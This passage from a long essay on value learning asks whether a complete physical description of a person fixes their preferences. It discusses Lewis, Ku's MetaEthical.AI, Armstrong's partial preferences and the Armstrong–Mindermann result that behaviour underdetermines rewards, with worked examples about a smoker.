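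He accepts that the principles may conflict, so that several compromises fit Karl about equally well. A compulsive thief's confused desires might be an example, and Paula's could be another. But he refuses to believe that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles. He calls this a "credo", and it protects his view from any counterexample.

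The two main principles cover what reaches Karl and how he moves, but not the states in between. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gives those states a larger role. An interpretation of Karl over time becomes a scheme, a function from his total physical state at a moment to his beliefs and desires. Lewis thinks the scheme should identify each attitude with some part of that physical state. The best scheme is the one that fits the principles best overall, across many people and times, and across circumstances that could have arisen but did not.

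### Ku's decision algorithm

June Ku has tried to turn a theory of this kind into a computer program. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (Ku, 2019) outlines the theory, and *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (Ku, 2021) explains the ideas behind it. The program is meant to give an AI an ethical goal based on what people would value if they made better decisions. To do this, it must first work out what a given brain believes and wants. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it.

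Ku models a brain as a causal Markov model and uses it to generate a causal model in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's causal models consist of variables and rules that give a variable's value from the values of its causes. They cover values that someone sets from outside as well as those that arise naturally. "Markov" means that the next state of the system, or the probability of each possible next state, depends only on the present one. The transition function T takes a brain state b and returns the next brain state T(b). Oesterheld's update rule d is a simple function of this kind for a whole world.

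A decision algorithm describes the same brain in different terms. Its states contain credences (degrees of belief), utilities, and the causal models that the brain represents. Its rule, D, takes a decision state and returns what comes next, including decisions.

An implementation map f connects the two descriptions by assigning a decision state to each brain state. There are then two routes from a brain state to a decision. We can let the brain run and translate the result, or translate first and let the algorithm compute the result. Ku requires both routes to lead to the same place:

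f(T(b)) = D(f(b))

This condition draws on the philosopher David Chalmers's work on when a physical system implements a computation.

A hypothetical tiny brain cycles through four physical states, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. The decision algorithm has two states, "craving" and "content", and each always leads to the other. Map A translates 1 and 3 as craving, and 2 and 4 as content. Map B translates 1 and 2 as craving, and 3 and 4 as content.

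| Starting state | Map A: run, then translate | Map A: translate, then compute | Map B: run, then translate | Map B: translate, then compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | content | content | craving | content |
| 2 | craving | craving | content | content |
| 3 | content | content | content | craving |
| 4 | craving | craving | craving | craving |

Map A passes because its two routes agree from every starting state. Map B fails because its routes disagree from states 1 and 3.

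Of the 16 ways to label four states with two words, only Map A and its mirror image, which swaps "craving" and "content", satisfy the condition. The condition fixes the pattern of changes but not which part of the pattern is the craving. In a larger model, inputs and outputs can distinguish the two maps. A state that follows hours without nicotine and leads to a hand reaching for the packet could not easily be labelled "content".

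The condition must also hold for states that never arise. Suppose that a pill would put this brain into a fifth state and keep it there. The algorithm implies that "content" and "craving" each lead to the other, so it would be wrong about what follows the fifth state whichever way we translated that state. The two-state algorithm is therefore false of this brain even if nobody ever gives it the pill.

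### Choosing among the algorithms that fit

Many algorithms pass the test for any given brain. We could give each of the four original states its own decision state, which would only rename the physics. We could also translate all four as "content" and use an algorithm in which content always leads to content. Both routes would give the same result every time, but we would learn nothing from the algorithm. Ku therefore adds four criteria for choosing the best algorithm.

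Compression favours algorithms that shorten the description of the brain's transition function. Listing the successors of four physical states takes 2 bits each, or 8 bits in total. The algorithm that renames the physics also needs 8 bits, while the two-state algorithm needs 1 bit for each of its two successors, or 2 bits in total. A full count must also include the length of the map, for the same reason as with the garden stone.

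Ambition counterbalances compression by favouring algorithms that explain as much as possible of what the brain does. Without it, the algorithm that translates everything as "content" would be chosen for its compression, because it needs no bits at all.

Probabilistic coherence requires the credences to obey the laws of probability. An interpretation scores lower if it makes Paula 70 per cent sure that the shop is open and 50 per cent sure that it is closed, because these add up to 120 per cent. Her credences should also agree with the causal models she represents. If her model implies that the pill ends cravings nine times out of ten, and she is certain she will take it, she should be about 90 per cent sure of losing the craving.

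Instrumental rationality requires a person's decisions to serve the utilities that the algorithm assigns her, in light of its credences. An algorithm does badly if it has her opening the window only to warm the room while knowing that it is freezing outside. Ku also applies this test to higher-order utility functions, which concern what to value and how to decide.

Ku calls these demands for sensible beliefs and decisions "charity", but they are weaker than Lewis's principle. They do not require Paula to share her interpreters' basic values. Ku does not expect all agents to have the same norms, and in Ku's account each brain determines its own higher-order utilities.

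Nobody could run this search on a real brain. A model with only 300 on-off parts has 2³⁰⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and there are 2 to the power of 2³⁰⁰ ways to sort those states into two groups. Ku says that the only strictly uncomputable part is the length of the shortest description, which could be replaced by a finite approximation, and that the rest may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". At one stage Ku had automated tests for about 42 per cent of the procedures, mostly the easier ones. The program is best read as a precise definition of what it would be for a brain to have certain preferences. The definition still leaves a choice open, because the four criteria can conflict and someone has to decide how much compression to give up for a given gain in rationality.

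### Armstrong's labelled models

Ku looks for one algorithm that covers as much of the brain as possible, while Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, starts with much smaller pieces. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, he observes that people assess situations with fragments of models, such as the passing thought that a friend is being silly or that an attitude like that won't win anyone a promotion. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a follow-up about a "non-human Alice", he uses this observation to define a partial preference, or "proto-preference". People imagine real or hypothetical situations and label some of the actions or outcomes in them as better or worse than others, and a partial preference is the model together with its label.

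He sees three ways to identify these fragments. One is to inspect the internal model directly, which is the only way to distinguish two systems that always behave alike. Another is to look for regret and surprise, which indicate that events did not match what the model predicted. A third is to trust certain statements in certain circumstances, since a relaxed, sober person confiding in an impersonal computer is more likely to be truthful than an insecure employee on stage in front of the whole office.

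Armstrong shows how such systems could differ with a poker player called Alice. Very few hands could beat hers, but her opponent, Bob, has been playing confidently. Alice may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to lose so that he will like her. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong gives her an algorithm with two heuristics. One, h₁, estimates her chance of winning from the cards she can see, as if Bob's hand were random. The other, h₂, estimates it from Bob's behaviour. A parameter a, between 0 and 1, determines how much each counts:

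P(win) = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂

One type of Alice calls (matches Bob's bet) if the result is above 0.5 and folds otherwise. Another type calls only if the result is below 0.5. If h₁ is 0.9 and h₂ is 0.2, there are four cases at the extreme values of a.

| Alice calls if P(win) is | a | P(win) | Action | Natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | calls | wants money, expects to win |
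| above 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | folds | wants money, expects to lose |
| below 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | folds | wants to lose, fears she would win |
| below 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | calls | wants to lose, expects to lose |

Two versions of Alice both call, but for opposite reasons, and two others both fold, also for opposite reasons. Someone watching the game can't tell which version is playing, but it seems that someone reading the algorithm can.

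These interpretations rely on the names Armstrong gave to the parts of the algorithm, as he warns. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob bluffs, so that a confident Bob probably has a weak hand. A low value of h₂ would then mean that she expects to win, and the Alice who folds at 0.2 would be folding in order to lose. To justify reading h₂ as an estimate of her chances, we need to know more about how it works. If it falls after Bob turns out to have had a good hand, and rises after a bad one, it is behaving like an estimate. It would also help if h₂ rose when Alice's own cards were better.

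Armstrong's other example is harder because the estimate keeps getting worse. In the word game Codenames, Bob gives the clue "Aquatic" to make Alice choose "Dolphin". Her model of how Bob associates words leads her to choose "New York", which is on the coast. Each mistake moves the model further from the truth, so she might be trying to lose. But suppose the faulty part belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him. Armstrong argues that we could then say she is trying to understand Bob and failing. Whether the faulty part counts as a mistake or as a sign that she wants to lose thus depends on how it connects with the rest of her mind.

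Applying this approach to the smokers means identifying what each woman imagines and how she labels it. If Paula pictures herself a year from now without cravings and labels the picture "better", she has a partial preference that Nora lacks, whether or not anyone offers her a pill. She may also label a cigarette "good" in the evening and "bad" the next morning. Armstrong expects such contradictions and collects the partial preferences before trying to reconcile them. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he described identifying people's internal models as the first of two core parts of his research. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes how he would then combine the partial preferences into a single utility function over histories of the world. He would sort them by level, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones, and work from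 the top down.

A critic in the discussion of the non-human Alice objected that terms such as "my models" and "my labels" have no rigorous definition. When Paula imagines what Nora wants, her brain runs a small model of Nora, with labels that are not Paula's preferences. An account must also specify whether reflexes express values. Armstrong said that they do not, though people's attitudes to their reflexes can. The critic expected most neuroscientists to say their methods are not good enough to read such models from a brain, and won't be within ten years. Armstrong conceded that his appeals to neuroscience were mostly science fiction for now. Even so, the critic considered his approach the most promising of its kind.

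### Valence as a common currency

Armstrong's labels "better" and "worse" need a physical counterpart, and valence is the leading candidate. Worley's *Values, Valence, and Alignment* draws on the philosopher Peter Carruthers to argue that human values are rooted in valence, so anyone who wants an AI to share those values must understand how they arise from it. Steven Byrnes goes further in *Valence & Normativity*, calling valence "the very substance out of which all normativity is built", though he adds that understanding it would not tell us everything about desires and values. Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, redescribe goals and values in terms of "affective taxis". In biology, taxis is movement towards or away from a stimulus, as when a bacterium swims towards sugar.

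A single scale would make very different things comparable. If Paula's brain rates a cigarette, a cup of tea and an early night on one scale, the ratings give a ranking of the three. We would have to define the scale physically, since "positive" is a value term. Presumably a positive rating is one that makes her more likely to take the option, so we would again be identifying a state by what it does.

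Steiner's reply, that valence belongs to a lower level of description than preferences, is convincing in a case like Paula's. Her brain may rate the thought of smoking at +5 after dinner, −2 during a coughing fit and +1 at the bus stop. None of these ratings is her preference about smoking. To find that, we have to know which situations matter and how to combine the ratings, and we can't learn either from the ratings. So even if every preference depends on valence, a complete record of valence would still need interpretation. Worley also acknowledges that many interacting systems lie between neurons and values, and that we don't know for certain what they all are.

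### Reward as evidence about values

John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed in 2024 that people treat their brain's reward signals as evidence about their values. They start from remarks such as "I thought I wanted that, but then I tried it and was disappointed", which describe a mistaken belief about what the speaker values. If people have beliefs about their own values, something must count as evidence for those beliefs, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that reward does.

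In their example, a man tries escamoles and enjoys them, so he raises his estimate of how much he values them. He then learns that he is eating ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers it. When someone tells him that escamoles are healthy, he can raise his estimate again without any new reward signal, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he reflects that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths. This aversion would have produced the disgust whatever his values were, so the disgust is weaker evidence than he first thought.

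Statisticians call this last step explaining away. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose that a cigarette gives Paula a burst of reward if she is addicted, if she truly values smoking, or both. Before taking the reward into account, she gives addiction and truly valuing smoking a probability of 0.5 each and treats them as independent. The probability of at least one is 0.75, so after a rewarding cigarette the probability that she values smoking rises to 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. If she then learns that she is addicted, the addiction fully accounts for the reward, and the probability that she values smoking falls back to 0.5.

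Two women could therefore get identical rewards from smoking and reach different conclusions about what they value, because their other beliefs differ. Those beliefs are also physical states of their brains. This approach explains Paula's situation better than valence alone does, because her craving can be strong even if she gives it little weight in judging what she values.

Wentworth and Lorell claim only that people reason as though there were something for these estimates to be right about. They leave open whether real values exist. One critic objected that someone who tries a dish and finds it disappointing has learned about the dish, not about their values. Another asked how anyone could tell a faulty reward signal from a correct one. Some people regard artificially produced pleasure as a malfunction, while others regard it as exactly what they want, and both views fit the same signals.

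Wentworth answered that good models often contain useful quantities that the data never fully determine. For example, if we use a standard statistical model of a gas to infer its temperature from the velocities of all its particles, a little uncertainty remains even though there is nothing else in the gas to measure. But this uncertainty is tiny, whereas the two sides in the dispute about pleasure disagree completely about what the signals mean. For a physical account of preference, it may be safer to look for the estimates themselves, since these are in the brain and affect what people do.

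### What a complete causal model must include

Lewis and Ku both start with far more information about a person than anyone has, but a definition can be correct even if nobody has the information to apply it. Ku accepts that a practical version would have to estimate preferences from ordinary data about people, but thinks it should be based on an accurate definition of what it is estimating.

A greater difficulty is that both also start from causal facts. P covers what would have happened in other circumstances, and Ku's condition applies to inputs that the brain never receives. A record of everything that actually happened doesn't obviously contain such facts, and finding them may require interventions.

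The causal model may also have to extend beyond the brain. Like Dennett, a commenter on Ku's 2021 talk noted that a thermostat's inner workings don't determine what it controls, since the same switch could run a heater or an air conditioner. The commenter argued that human brains raise the same problem. A new superintelligence might infer that people value pleasant brain states if it first met someone with a wire stimulating the brain's pleasure centres, but that they value nutritious food and healthy children if it first met people in their ancestral environment.

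Ku replied that the simplest systems have beliefs and desires only about their own sensory states, and that more complex systems can refer to the causes of those states by reasoning about them. Lewis also wants the beliefs that govern behaviour to be "in the head". In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker calls Lewis's strategy the most explicit and well-developed internalist strategy he knows of.

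### Minds built differently

Functionalists can attribute the same preference to brains and machines made of different materials if some state in each plays the same role. They have more trouble with a state that doesn't play its usual role. Lewis discusses a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state S stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. S has this meaning because of what it does in calculators of this model. Suppose a manufacturing defect makes S do something else in one of them. If we examined this calculator alone, we would have no reason to link S with that number. Lewis thinks we could still correctly say that the number is in register 17 when this calculator is in S, because that is what S means in the 58C generally.

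Lewis applies the same reasoning to Karl. If a certain state is a desire for fame in most human beings, Karl desires fame when he is in that state, even if it has unusual effects in him. This allows for exceptions, as long as they are rare, but it makes Karl's desires depend partly on what happens in other people's heads. Lewis admits that this conflicts with the intuition that Karl's desires belong to Karl alone.

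Lewis's and Ku's theories can conflict because Ku's procedure fits a decision algorithm to each brain separately. Suppose a stroke leaves Paula with the brain state that makes other smokers reach for a cigarette, but the state no longer has any effect in her. Lewis's theory implies that she still craves cigarettes, if other smokers are of her kind. In Ku's theory, it is hard to see how the state could be a desire, because it has no role in her decisions.

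It is also unclear which kind to use. Paula is a mammal, a human being and a smoker, and the best scheme for one of these groups may not be the best for another. Lewis accepts that her desires would then be partly indeterminate. He suggests that we could credit her only with the desires on which the schemes agree or, more daringly, with all the desires she has under any of them. He also considers whether human brains might differ so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl, as he is and as he might have been. Lewis's theory would then give much the same results as one that treats each person separately.

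### How much charity contributes

Like Dennett's method, Lewis's Principle of Charity uses the word "ought". Lewis's improved version removes it by requiring one set of basic values to explain both our desires and those of Karl, the person being interpreted. But the physical facts are supposed to determine our desires too. An interpretation in which everyone longs for pain would make Karl resemble us just as closely. Lewis's other principles have to rule out this interpretation, for instance on the grounds that people pull their hands away from flames and have plenty of evidence that flames hurt.

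McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, attacks Davidson's principle of charity, which takes people to be mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. He argues that if interpretation were inherently charitable, sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, would not arise. Since they do arise, he concludes that attributing beliefs does not require charity. This objection has less force against Lewis's improved version, which attributes to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence. But charity about desires still favours familiar values over strange ones, so someone with truly unusual basic values may be interpreted as having ordinary values and odd beliefs.

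Ku avoids that problem by asking only for coherence and instrumental rationality, but Paula's lapses then become hard to interpret. In one algorithm, she wants to smoke less and often fails. In another, she has a separate desire for each combination of company, food and mood, and always acts on the relevant one. Instrumental rationality favours the second algorithm, while compression favours the first because it is much shorter. How often Paula acts against her preferences therefore depends on how the two criteria are weighted, which is a normative assumption that the causal model of her brain does not supply.

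Lewis would look for such weights in common sense, and Armstrong in the models people use to interpret one another. People largely agree about when someone is angry, or too drunk to think clearly. Armstrong argues that the assumptions behind these judgments are part of what "human values" means, so we should extract them from human brains. His critic replied that these assumptions are as hard to identify as the preferences they are supposed to reveal. Armstrong agreed, but he thinks we can find both by looking inside the algorithm. He acknowledges he is assuming that the labels in people's models, once reconciled with one another, are their actual preferences.

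## Why behaviour fits many different sets of preferences

Each construction so far has needed an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. The logit rule assumes that people choose better options more often, Oesterheld has to say how often his imagined chooser makes mistakes, and Ku has to decide how much rationality to expect of a brain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that such an assumption can't be derived from observation alone. If they are right, even a complete record of an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its preferences, so either some other physical fact does or nothing does.

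### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy π:

p(R) = π

All of the agent's skill, forgetfulness and bias belongs to the planner.

The observer in this setting knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation, including situations that never come up, so she would learn nothing more by watching for longer. Her only remaining task is to work out which planner and which reward function produce the person's behaviour.

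For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Suppose Paula spends 80 evenings out of 100 alone, smokes on every one of them, and never smokes in company. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build three "degenerate" pairs directly from a policy.

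- **Fully rational.** The reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The planner takes the action with the highest reward.
- **Fully anti-rational.** The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. The planner takes the action with the lowest reward.
- **Indifferent.** The reward is always 0, and the planner ignores it.

| Planner | Smoke, alone | Abstain, alone | Smoke, in company | Abstain, in company |
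|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Ignores the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The woman in each of the three rows smokes alone and abstains in company. The first gets exactly what she wants every evening, the second never does, and the third wants nothing.

Less contrived pairs fit as well. Paula may always want to smoke but refrain out of politeness when she has guests. Or she may always want to abstain but manage it only when someone is watching. Or smoking when she is alone may be just a habit, which would make her much like the indifferent woman. Her response to the pill doesn't show which pair is correct, because we can extend each pair to cover it. If she always wants to smoke, for example, she may take the pill out of politeness too.

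The choice matters to anyone who wants to help Paula. Suppose a friend buys her cigarettes with probability q and otherwise hides the packet, and that the wrong decision leaves her worse off by M. Her expected loss is (1 − q)M if she wants to smoke and qM if she wants to abstain. These add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

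### One frequency, several readings

In practice, researchers allow only a few planners. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality. It is the logit rule with an added parameter β for how rational the person is:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the option)

If β is 0, people choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best option. From Paula's 80 per cent, we can infer only that β times the difference in utility between smoking and abstaining is 1.39. The difference could be 1.39 with a β of 1, or 0.69 with a β of 2. It could also be −1.39 with a β of −1, in which case she prefers to abstain but tends to choose the worse option. Researchers exclude this last possibility by assuming that β is positive, which is sensible but isn't inferred from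 her record.

Economists often interpret the same frequencies differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares two fields that infer preferences from sequences of choices, the first in econometrics and the second in machine learning. In the econometric models, people always take their best option, and their choices look random only because researchers don't observe everything that affects those choices. On this interpretation, Paula made no mistakes, because something about the 20 other evenings, such as her mood, made abstaining better for her. If we assume noisy rationality instead, abstaining on those evenings was a mistake. Both fields arrive at the same logit probabilities, so counting more evenings can't show which interpretation is right.

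### Gaps that remain for a rational agent

Even if we know that someone is rational, we may not be able to recover her rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a theorem about this for cases where we know the planner, the way one state leads to another, and how much the agent discounts the future. However much behaviour we observe, two reward functions r and r′ remain indistinguishable if

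r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

Here, s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, and E means the average over possible next states.

Suppose that smoking leaves Paula with a craving the next evening, abstaining does not, and γ is 0.9. Under r, smoking is always worth 2 and abstaining 0. If we set Φ to 10 for evenings with a craving and 0 for evenings without one, we get r′.

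| State this evening | Action | r | r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | Smoke | 2 | 2 + 10 − 9 = 3 |
| Craving | Abstain | 0 | 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 |
| No craving | Smoke | 2 | 2 + 0 − 9 = −7 |
| No craving | Abstain | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

Under r, Paula enjoys smoking. Under r′, she would get more reward from abstaining on any single evening, but she smokes because she values having a craving the next day. Once we include future rewards, smoking is better than abstaining by exactly 2 in both states under both functions, so she behaves the same way. But the functions differ on whether she likes having the craving.

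A change in Paula's circumstances could show whether her preferences are r or r′. If a pill prevented cravings whatever she did, she would go on smoking under r and stop under r′. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observing a rational agent in enough different environments removes this kind of ambiguity. But further observation doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because the observer in their setup already knows what the person would do in every situation.

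Other recent work gives similar results. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a driver whose performance depends on a distance Y, with reward αY. If we don't know α, even complete data on actions and distances won't let us calculate the expected reward or tell whether a greater distance is better or worse. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to another player's policy. Seeing only one fixed pair of policies may leave the responder's exact reward undetermined, so the paper looks instead for any reward that leads to roughly the same responses. One pair may not be enough to find even that. Such a reward is enough to predict the responder, but it doesn't tell us what the responder wants.

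### Whether simplicity picks out the right pair

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given planner-reward pair. They argue that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible.

1. Take the shortest program that produces any pair compatible with the policy. Call its length K bits.
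2. Add a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward. The program now produces the policy.
3. Add another short instruction that turns the policy into a degenerate pair, for instance by combining a reward of 0 with a planner that always returns this policy.

If the added instructions take at most c bits, each degenerate pair has a program of at most K + c bits. No compatible pair has a program shorter than K, so the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward also changes the program's length by at most c bits. Any sensible account of Paula is therefore about as simple as one in which she wants the opposite and reliably acts against her wants.

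The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, meaning one in which these instructions are short, though there is no agreed standard for how short. In such a language, other measures of simplicity don't help much. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the indifferent agent, because its planner takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated excludes all three degenerate pairs, but we could still meet that requirement by dividing Paula's situations into two groups and calling her indifferent in one and fully rational in the other.

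Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the right pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones, and they support this with informal arguments. One is that human biases take a lot of detail to describe. In an experiment on anchoring (the influence of irrelevant numbers on judgment), the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of these people would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake, and do the same for every other bias in every situation. In the three degenerate pairs, by contrast, people either never make mistakes or always make the worst possible choice.

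They also point out that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person, so a sensible pair contains information about who is judging. Finally, thousands of years of work on rationality have not produced a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

In the reviews NIPS (2018) published, one referee called the submitted version's assumption about complexity strong and unjustified, but found the explanation convincing after reading the reply. The referee saw little new in the result about worst-case losses and considered the argument about simplicity the paper's main contribution.

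A later critic thought that the informal arguments failed. Suppose the simplest way to generate Paula's behaviour is to calculate it from her actual wants and way of planning. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain this calculation and add something to it. If the right pair takes 1,000 bits and a degenerate one takes 1,010, a simplicity prior favours the right pair by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. If the right pair instead needs 300 extra bits to record what counts as a mistake, the same prior counts overwhelmingly against it. We can't tell from the theorem which of these is true.

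Armstrong replied that a correct pair yields both the behaviour and a detailed list of biases, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive the list from the behaviour. This is evidence for the conjecture, but the critic is correct that a pair can contain more information than the behaviour without needing a longer program. A better reason to doubt that favouring simplicity would identify Paula's preferences is that the shortest program for her behaviour probably describes something like a network of neurons, with no separate planner or reward. The critic also thought such a division was unlikely to appear by itself. We would then have to impose one ourselves, and the degenerate divisions are the simplest.

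### Angels and general relativity

Physics has this kind of ambiguity too. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can change the relative odds of the two theories, but this is harmless because both make the same predictions. He argues that the difference does matter for preferences, because two accounts of someone's preferences that predict the same behaviour can imply opposite ways of helping them.

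One commenter gave the example of a man who drinks a lot of coffee. An observer could decide that he wishes he drank less but cannot wake up without it. The observer could also decide that he wants heroin, since he would seek it after trying it, and that his failure to try it is a mistake. Both theories can predict everything he does if each includes a suitable account of his irrationality.

The critic of the simplicity argument compared preferences with laws of nature. In a Game of Life world, the neighbour-counting rule and the first frame together determine the whole history. An empty first frame and a "law" that lists every later frame also determine it. If such alternatives defeated Occam's razor, the critic argued, we couldn't find the laws of physics either.

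The comparison is useful, but physicists can also set up a new first frame and see whether the rule still works. A law that only lists one history can't be used to predict another. To run the same test on Paula, we would have to change what she wants while keeping her planner fixed. But we could only know we had done this if we already knew which parts of her are her preferences and which are her planner. If the pill makes her smoke less, it may have removed a desire, or a weakness that kept her from getting what she already wanted.

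Some philosophers would say that general relativity with angels and general relativity without them are the same theory written in two ways. If we took the same view of planner-reward pairs that produce the same behaviour, there would be no fact about whether Paula wants to smoke. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to use something besides her behaviour to determine what she wants.

### Adding normative assumptions

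Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions, such as "people are at least weakly rational" or "anchoring is a bias". The theorem also applies to human observers, yet people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Lewis's principle of charity is one such assumption.

A single strong assumption can be very useful. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Google Maps that assumed travellers are rational and used 110 million trips to fit a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters. The resulting recommendations improved the study's measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The assumption is plausible for drivers, who are fairly good at finding their way, but much less plausible for someone struggling with an addiction.

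Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume resource rationality, which treats many apparent biases as sensible uses of limited time, attention and memory. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. They say this assumption, which restricts the planner more than simplicity does, may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. It would exclude the anti-rational woman, because working out the best action and then doing the opposite saves no effort. But it may not tell us whether Paula still has the wish that her habit once served. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if we explain biases as good solutions to our ancestors' problems, we assume that human goals are roughly those of evolution, which they say is certainly false.

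One can also change people to fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied whether they could get people to express preferences that more closely match the model a learning system assumes. RLHF means training an AI on people's judgments of its behaviour.

What Paula wants is a fact about her, so a normative assumption that links her wants to her behaviour is better understood as part of a definition of "want" than as a breach of the ban on hidden value terms. It can sound like a breach, partly because Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". Such an assumption can pass the fifth test if we can state it in physical terms. "A want tends to bring about what it is a want for" may meet this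 condition, but "anchoring is a bias" does not until someone says what makes an influence a bias.

Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, claiming that having preferences is "not a fact about the world" but an interpretation adopted for some purpose. We use Dennett's intentional stance to predict behaviour and Armstrong's preference stance to find out what would satisfy someone. We take the preference stance by instinct because our evolved empathy lets us model other people as versions of ourselves. People once explained thunder by saying that Thor was angry, which felt simple because human brains already contain the machinery for modelling anger. Anyone without that machinery would find electromagnetism far simpler. Armstrong thinks a superintelligent machine could predict and manipulate us perfectly and conclude, without being wrong, that we are fully rational.

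A commenter, Veedrac, objected that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is mistaken about the world. He compared preference with temperature. We can number temperatures so that hotter things get higher numbers or lower ones, and neither scale is simpler, yet some things really are hotter than others. In the same way, we might be able to choose how to model preferences without being able to choose what people prefer. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us, and that it is enough for us to have preferences in a subjective sense.

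The temperature analogy shows that Armstrong's conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, because the theorem concerns mathematical functions that give the same behaviour, and there is more to a person than her behaviour. But ice melts when it gets hotter whichever temperature scale we use, so we can tell which end of the scale is hot. The analogy works only if preferences have something that plays the same role. Veedrac suggests the emotional state of liking one thing more than another. To support a physical account, he would have to say which physical states these are and why they count as liking and not its opposite.

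### Looking inside the mechanism

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers only behaviour, and they accept that we might learn more by reading an agent's algorithm, as with the poker player Alice. In the essay *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does in every situation. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm that produces this behaviour. Structured white-box knowledge also includes correct labels for the algorithm's parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

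White-box knowledge removes some ambiguities. If nothing in Paula's brain compares smoking with abstaining before she lights up, the claim that she carefully chose the better option is false. We can also see which program is running, so we no longer have to choose between programs by their length.

The labels for the agent's parts remain uncertain. In Armstrong's simplest diagram, we can swap "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the arrows between the parts. We could also draw the boundaries so that the action selector contains almost the whole agent, while "beliefs" and "preferences" only pass signals to it. This labelling closely resembles the indifferent pair, and it is simpler than a sensible one because we don't have to specify where each part ends.

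Armstrong would exclude such labellings by saying more about what each label means. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so new evidence should affect the preference part less. Adding more such conditions leaves fewer labellings that fit. Functionalists would welcome this approach, and could exclude the anti-rational woman by defining a positive rating as one that makes a person more likely to choose an option. That definition wouldn't settle whether Paula's craving is one of her preferences or an obstacle to them, since the craving also makes her more likely to smoke.

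One commenter asked what would happen if no part of the mechanism corresponded to preferences. An onlooker might calculate them from several features of an agent that never does the calculation itself. Armstrong accepted that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, and said that the model would then be in the onlooker's head. Another commenter thought that even a machine would find preferences a useful concept. A hockey match, for example, is easier to describe if we separate what each team wants from how it plays, because the teams' goals change when they switch ends after the first period. Armstrong replied that a division that is simple for humans might not be simple for a mind that works differently, but he thought the question was worth investigating.

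### Preference as the wrong category

The trouble may instead come from assuming that Paula has a single preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept, since it specifies only that one option ranks above another. The word can refer to a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or an overall judgment in its favour. These may conflict in Paula's case. She is disposed to smoke when alone, but may enjoy only the first cigarette and may judge that she would do better to abstain. The rival accounts of her behaviour would then all be partly right, because they describe different things.

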